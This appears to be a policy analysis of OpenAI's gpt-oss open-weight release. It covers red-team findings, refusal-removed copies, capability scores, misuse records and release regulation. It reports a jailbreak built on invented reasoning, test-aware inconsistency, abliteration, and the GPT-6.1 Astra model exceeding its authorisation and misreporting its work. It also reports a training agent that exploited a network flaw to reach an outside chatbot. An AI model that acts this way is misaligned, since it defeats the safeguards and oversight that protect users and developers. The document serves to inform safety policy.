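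Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes the October symposium where 15 of the teams presented. Charles Ye and a teammate had added made-up reasoning to a user's message, for instance about a policy that let anyone with a lucky coin receive restricted information. When they examined the model's internal activity, the added text looked like the model's own reasoning about policy. Durner presented several other flaws, including leaks from documents an application had given the model, and received an honourable mention for showing that the model behaved inconsistently when it appeared to recognise a test. A model that hides its abilities during tests could mislead its developer, but finding such behaviour in gpt-oss-20b doesn't show that it affected OpenAI's results for the larger model.

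Contest entrants could not check the conclusion on which the release depended. OpenAI had based its worst-case estimate on fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b, but the contest covered only the smaller model, and its rules barred entrants from retraining or altering the weights, though they could inspect them.

This outside testing also came too late to change the decision. OpenAI could have let outsiders try most of these attacks on a hosted version during the delay. It could then have strengthened the model's default behaviour before release, though the refusals would have been just as easy to remove.

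The findings were still useful for other models, because the trick with invented deliberations also worked on o4-mini, which OpenAI could fix on its own servers.

### Copies without refusals

People began getting around the model's refusals within hours. Altman announced the release at 10 am Pacific time on 5 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025) cites, among other jailbreaks, a post on X about changing the model's chat format and overriding its chain of thought. The post's identification number dates it to 1:13 pm the same day.

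A day later, on 6 August, a Hugging Face user called huihui-ai created a permanently altered copy of gpt-oss-20b without refusals, according to PromptLayer's *Huihui-gpt-oss-20b-BF16-abliterated*. The user made it using abliteration, which suppresses the internal signals associated with refusing. By 12 August, a compressed version, mradermacher's *Huihui-gpt-oss-20b-BF16-abliterated-i1-GGUF*, had 10,484 downloads. On 7 August, another developer had published a version based on huihui-ai's, and PromptLayer's *OpenAi-GPT-oss-20b-abliterated-uncensored-NEO-Imatrix-gguf* puts its downloads at 52,000.

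A separately made copy from a group called Jinx had 57,200 listed downloads by mid-September 2025. On Ollama, a service that installs models with a single command, huihui-ai's *gpt-oss-abliterated* was available in both sizes and had 139,400 listed downloads in June 2026.

The number of users is hard to estimate from these download counts, because automated systems can download a model repeatedly and one person may try several versions. DEV.co's *Huihui-gpt-oss-20b-BF16-abliterated* lists 40,000 downloads over 30 days, so some of the other counts may also be monthly figures rather than totals. Still, tens of thousands of downloads show that altered copies spread beyond a small group of specialists.

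OpenAI had tested a version of gpt-oss-120b with the refusals removed and assumed that others would make one, so the copies are consistent with its reasoning. The copies from huihui-ai may be less capable than OpenAI's version, since huihui-ai calls its method "a crude, proof-of-concept implementation". They also have no extra training in biology or hacking, although such training added little in OpenAI's tests.

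Other models that did not refuse requests were already common before gpt-oss was released. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 of them on Hugging Face and found that the number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The count is generous, since it includes models from 2022 such as GPT-J. Anyone who only wanted such a model therefore already had thousands to choose from, so gpt-oss could add to the danger only by being more capable or easier to run.

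10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked such copies from January 2024 to March 2026. Other users repackaged each original altered model an average of 2.4 times, usually in compressed formats that run on ordinary computers. After one prolific account disappeared from Hugging Face, copies of its models remained available elsewhere. Altering models became much easier in November 2025, when a free tool reduced the work to one command. The number of new altered models rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

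gpt-oss can account for only a modest part of this supply. Western models make up 57% of the altered models that 10a Labs counted, and Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Mistral's models make up 84% of the Western ones whose origin was identifiable. That leaves about 9% of the total for gpt-oss and every other Western model together. The share says little about current demand, though, since gpt-oss did not exist for most of the period.

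### Capability scores from outside OpenAI

OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models in biology but not in hacking. CAISI later partly filled this gap when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model Moonshot AI released in November 2025. Its evaluation gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on two public hacking tests.

| Model | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (hosted) | 73.5 | 65.6 |
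| Opus 4 (hosted) | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| gpt-oss | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 35.5 | 36.0 |

gpt-oss beat R1-0528, the main rival in OpenAI's biology comparison, by 14 points on Cybench and six on CVE-Bench. The release therefore probably did advance what open-weight models could do in hacking. The scores don't settle this, because they leave out two other open-weight models of that summer, the original Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. But they suggest that if OpenAI had extended its argument about marginal risk to hacking, the argument would have been weaker there than in biology.

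OpenAI's other argument, that gpt-oss was below High capability, has better support. GPT-5 did far better on both tests, and OpenAI did not treat any model as High in cybersecurity until February 2026. gpt-oss had also lost part of its lead over other open-weight models by November 2025, when Kimi K2 Thinking scored eight points higher on CVE-Bench.

CAISI's science results fit OpenAI's claim about biology only loosely, because they cover science in general. In CAISI's tests, gpt-oss scored 71.2 on GPQA and R1-0528 scored 81.3. OpenAI had reported 80.1 for gpt-oss-120b on the same test, so part of the gap between the two models may come from how CAISI ran gpt-oss.

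In *Is GPT-OSS Good?*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared eight open-weight models on ten general tests and ranked gpt-oss-20b seventh and gpt-oss-120b last. These rankings need to be treated cautiously as evidence that the release added little danger. The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b 66% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which OpenAI reported 90%. They generally limited answers to 2,000 tokens, which may have cut off the models' reasoning before they reached an answer. OpenAI found that even the smaller model used more than 20,000 tokens per problem on competition mathematics. Bi and colleagues also averaged their own results with published ones, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

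### Records of misuse

In August 2025, within weeks of the release, the security company ESET reported PromptLock, malware that used gpt-oss-20b to write scripts for finding, stealing and encrypting files. It turned out to be a research prototype from New York University. ESET could identify the model because the program's code named it. A fraudulent email or break-in plan written with gpt-oss would contain no such trace.

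10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that used or recommended models without refusals, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. An AI model did the classification, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements. The findings also don't show whether anyone used the applications in an attack. Dolphin, a family of altered models, was the most popular choice and powered 30% of the applications. 10a Labs did not single out gpt-oss.

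A lack of reports would be weak evidence that nobody has misused gpt-oss, because OpenAI receives no records from copies on other people's computers. An investigator could learn of misuse only by seizing the computer, finding the model's name in malicious code, or hearing about it from the person responsible.

How much silence should reassure anyone depends on how often misuse would come to light. Let *p* be the chance, before looking for reports, that serious misuse has occurred, and *d* the chance that such misuse would become public and be traced to gpt-oss. If no report appears, the chance that misuse has occurred falls to

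$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose *p* is 20%. The absence of reports lowers it to about 18% if one case in ten would come to light, and to about 2% if nine in ten would. These numbers are invented, but for ordinary crime involving gpt-oss, such as fraud, the proportion that would come to light is probably closer to one in ten than nine in ten.

The absence of reported attacks is more informative about the catastrophes that the Preparedness Framework covers. An attack that killed thousands of people would be noticed, although investigators might never learn which model had helped. But such attacks are rare, and 16 months without one would be likely even if gpt-oss had raised the risk considerably. OpenAI's capability tests are still better evidence about that risk than the absence of a disaster.

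### OpenAI's later open-weight models

Later in 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters that it describes as safety reasoning models built on gpt-oss. They classify text, so a business can use them to check another model's inputs and outputs or to label harmful posts on a website. Companies that run open-weight models therefore have one of the filters they would otherwise need to build or buy, but the filter does not restrain someone who runs gpt-oss alone and wants harmful answers.

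Cisco also tested the safeguard models as chatbots, although OpenAI recommends the original gpt-oss models for that use. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 79% of the time against the larger safeguard model and 92% against the smaller, more often than against the original model of the same size. These results are a good reason not to use the safeguard models for chat, but they do not measure how well the models classify text.

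OpenAI does not appear to have released a general successor to gpt-oss by December 2026. In April, OpenAI still described gpt-oss-120b on its Hugging Face page as its most advanced open model. Amazon's Ergo led the American models in Raschka's December comparison.

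## Who can require a delay

Nobody outside OpenAI could have made it postpone gpt-oss in July 2025. Governments have gained influence over release dates since then, but in the United States they have relied mostly on requests and companies' own promises. The main laws on advanced AI apply their strictest duties to models trained with computing power above certain thresholds, and gpt-oss-120b almost certainly falls below them.

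### Who could have stopped gpt-oss

OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's safety committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Altman did not mention the committee when he announced the postponement.

The US government had no comparable power. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that on its first day in office, in January 2025, the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era requirement to submit safety tests to the government. Even under that rule, companies had to share information but did not have to wait for permission.

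The states had nothing in force either. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing duties on developers of large models, as Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) recounts. Its narrower successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025, after gpt-oss had been released. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor did not sign it until December.

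The European Union came closest to being able to require a delay. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Models already on the EU market by that date have until August 2027 to comply, while later models must comply from the start. By missing its July date, OpenAI lost the two-year grace period for gpt-oss. There is no sign that this affected the decision to delay, and if anything it was a reason not to wait.

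### The White House and GPT-5.6

A year later, the US government did ask OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, a hosted model family whose strongest member is called Sol. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. According to Axios' source, officials intervened because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills.

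OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June 2026 it opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the government. It released the models to everyone 13 days later, on 9 July. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) calls this a postponement, although some customers had access throughout.

OpenAI's policy would have allowed a full launch in June. It treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in both cybersecurity and biology, and judged that its safeguards reduced the risks enough. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one, so OpenAI placed it below Critical. Roytburg and Nolan also report that the company had used 700,000 chip-hours to attack its own system in search of weaknesses, and planned two more weeks of human testing before the wider launch.

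The government then did its own testing through CAISI, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI published its findings in two safety reports, one for the preview and another, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), on the day of the general release. Officials had no published standard for the model to meet, and OpenAI pointed out that the government was still working on one.

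Accounts differ on who made the decision. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official cited an executive order of 2 June that rules out mandatory licensing and sets up a voluntary arrangement for companies to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. OpenAI also described its cooperation as voluntary, but objected to this kind of process as a long-term default.

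Formally, the decision was OpenAI's. But earlier that June the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic took both offline although it disputed the order. OpenAI had good reason to expect that a refusal could bring similar treatment. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, calls this use of existing powers "a backdoor licensing regime". Critics are right in their main complaint that a company that receives an informal request has no published criteria to meet and no decision to appeal.

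Officials' options are less clear for an open-weight model. They can restrict a hosted service before or after launch, and they eased the limits on Anthropic's models within weeks. An order against an open-weight model would do little unless it came before publication. The developer also could not offer the compromise OpenAI found for GPT-5.6, because any early customer with the weights could copy them.

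### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made the next decision itself. On 28 September 2026 it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a hosted model planned for October. The concerns came from its own researchers, according to Beaumont.

The problem this time was how the model behaved, whereas the tests for gpt-oss had mostly measured what people could do with it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain describes a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness, which is when a model gives up on a difficult task. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but a model that has learned to keep going may also exceed limits it should respect.

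*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Jain's statement gave no scores or pass mark, but it was more informative than Altman's July 2025 post, which named no test or fault. However, OpenAI eventually published a detailed paper and model card for gpt-oss, because it released that model.

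Academics welcomed the decision but disliked how it was made. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argues that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Barez also warns that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may not fix the cause.

Cancelling the release also dealt with only part of the danger. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that most of the recent incidents with OpenAI's agents happened during internal work rather than during customer use. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally.

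The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. According to its system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the model customers already had, on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). But it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was one of the two faults for which OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

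GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been a large improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra, but the comparisons thezvi quotes are all with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether it was. OpenAI also faced commercial pressure. Bloomberg (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved enough or OpenAI accepted a weaker result.

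### OpenAI's release reviews

The day after that release, OpenAI described how it now makes these decisions in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model passes through three stages, and needs a safety review to move from one to the next:

- research, in which OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation
- internal deployment, in which employees use it for real work
- external deployment, in which customers get it

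日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that during internal deployment, a model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so employees' use can reveal faults that isolated tests miss. Before external release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and reviews the alarms its monitors raised during internal use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

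OpenAI could use most of this process for an open-weight model. Internal deployment would be especially useful because it provides some evidence from real users before publication. After release, though, OpenAI relies on four layers of protection: the model's own alignment, limits on what it can access, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring. Only the alignment comes with the weights, and fine-tuning can undo it.

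The final decision stays with OpenAI. The company writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that the board's safety committee oversees them. It has also agreed to give access to four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this will include unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on each organisation's task. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objects that none of them can read the company's Slack and only two seem free to talk to employees. The four organisations can publish criticism, which may embarrass OpenAI into waiting, but neither report says they can stop a release.

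OpenAI links this programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding.

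### Why the stakes differ for a hosted model

A developer can correct a mistake with a hosted model after launch. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT that August, for example, about a month after its general release. This makes extra testing before launch less valuable than it would be for an open-weight model, as a simple comparison shows. Let Δ be the amount by which further tests reduce the chance of releasing a dangerous model, *h* the harm such a model would do per day, and *T* the number of days people would use it. If waiting *D* days costs *b* per day in lost benefits, the delay is worthwhile when

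$$\Delta \, h \, T > b \, D$$

For a hosted model, *T* is how long the developer takes to notice the danger and fix it. For an open-weight model, it is how long people keep using the copies. If the first were 30 days and the second three years, to use invented numbers, the same tests would be worth about 36 times as much for the open-weight model. The ratio would be smaller if users soon moved to newer models. It would also be smaller for a catastrophe that could happen in the first week, since the developer of a hosted model might not react in time either.

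Even a developer in full control of a model may react slowly. On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training used a flaw in the company's network settings to send a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but nobody can build one for copies of gpt-oss.

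### What the law asks of an open-weight developer

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the most relevant laws, and none of them requires a developer to obtain approval before publishing a model. They mainly require companies to assess risks and disclose information, and the strictest duties apply to models trained with more than a set number of basic arithmetic operations.

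| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the strictest duties | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations, plus yearly revenue above $500 million | 10^26 operations, plus yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties above it | test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical incidents | publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
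| Exemption for open weights | partial, and only below the threshold | none | none |
| Start | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The EU also places lighter duties on developers of general-purpose models below its threshold. The European Commission's guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if it can produce language and took more than 10^23 operations to train, a definition that covers gpt-oss-120b. A developer that publishes such a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documents the Act otherwise requires. It still needs a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of its training data, though the summary need not reveal much. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, a hosted model, names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and describes its other public datasets only in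 general terms.

The Act gives the Commission some power over releases. The Commission can treat a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission would have to use this power before an open-weight model is published, but developers have no general duty to show it a model like gpt-oss beforehand.

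The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further for models above the threshold. A company that signs it promises to release such a model only if the company judges the systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest any of the three systems comes to requiring a delay, although the company makes the first judgement itself.

SB 53 likewise depends heavily on what companies promise. A large developer chooses what goes in its safety framework, but California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if the developer doesn't follow it. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to cover both the California law and the EU code, and said that the Preparedness Framework remains its foundation. The risks covered in the new document include a model that acts on its own in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them. A company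 that promised to withhold such a model and then released it could face a penalty, though it could rewrite the promise first if it published the change and its reasons.

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature dropped that ban in later amendments, which brought the law close to California's.

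The duty to report incidents is also weaker in practice for open-weight models, since a developer cannot report misuse that it never hears about.

A court could order a delay under older, more general laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as public nuisance and unfair competition. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra the next day. Lawsuits are slow, so a ruling would probably come too late to stop a particular release.

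### The computing threshold and gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI's figure of 2.1 million H100-hours makes it possible to estimate where gpt-oss-120b stands. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If every chip had run at full speed throughout, the total would have been

$$2.1 \times 10^{6} \text{ hours} \times 3600 \text{ seconds} \times 10^{15} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

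Real training runs lose much of this capacity because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, a plausible figure for a large run, the total is about 3 × 10^24. The EU threshold is more than three times this estimate, and the California and New York thresholds are 33 times it.

The estimate depends partly on the assumed numerical precision. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, which would raise the theoretical maximum to 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. To cross the threshold in practice, OpenAI would have had to keep its chips running at two-thirds of that higher speed, which is unlikely.

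It's also unclear whether the 2.1 million hours include the reinforcement learning that followed the initial training. The laws also count later training. But at 40% utilisation, the total would have to reach about 6.9 million hours to cross the EU threshold, so the later training would need more than twice as much computing as OpenAI reported.

A second method suggests that even 3 × 10^24 is too high. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. At that rate, 3 × 10^24 operations would be enough to train the model, which has 5.1 billion active parameters, on nearly 100 trillion tokens, but OpenAI describes its training text only as "trillions" of tokens. The model therefore almost certainly falls below all three thresholds.

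Under these laws, a developer could publish an equivalent of gpt-oss-120b today without running any of OpenAI's biology or hacking tests, unless the Commission had designated the model. SB 53 would not apply to a small company with no larger models. OpenAI ran those tests because it considered High capability plausible enough to check for.

Lawmakers still have good reasons to base thresholds on computing power, since a developer can estimate it before training begins and no one has to agree on which tests measure danger. But training methods keep improving, so a given amount of computing produces a more capable model each year. A threshold low enough to cover gpt-oss would also cover many harmless models.

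Computing power is an even worse guide to what happens after release. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training. For gpt-oss-120b, that is about 700,000 H100-hours, or $1.4 million to $2.1 million at $2 to $3 an hour. An attacker with the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed might stay below this limit. The people who published copies with the refusals removed needed only a tiny fraction of that computing power.

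A better rule would use computing power only to decide which models need a closer look, and then base duties on test results. The EU can partly do this through its power to designate smaller models. For open-weight models, the tests would have to take place before publication and include hostile fine-tuning. A regulator would also need to see the pass marks.
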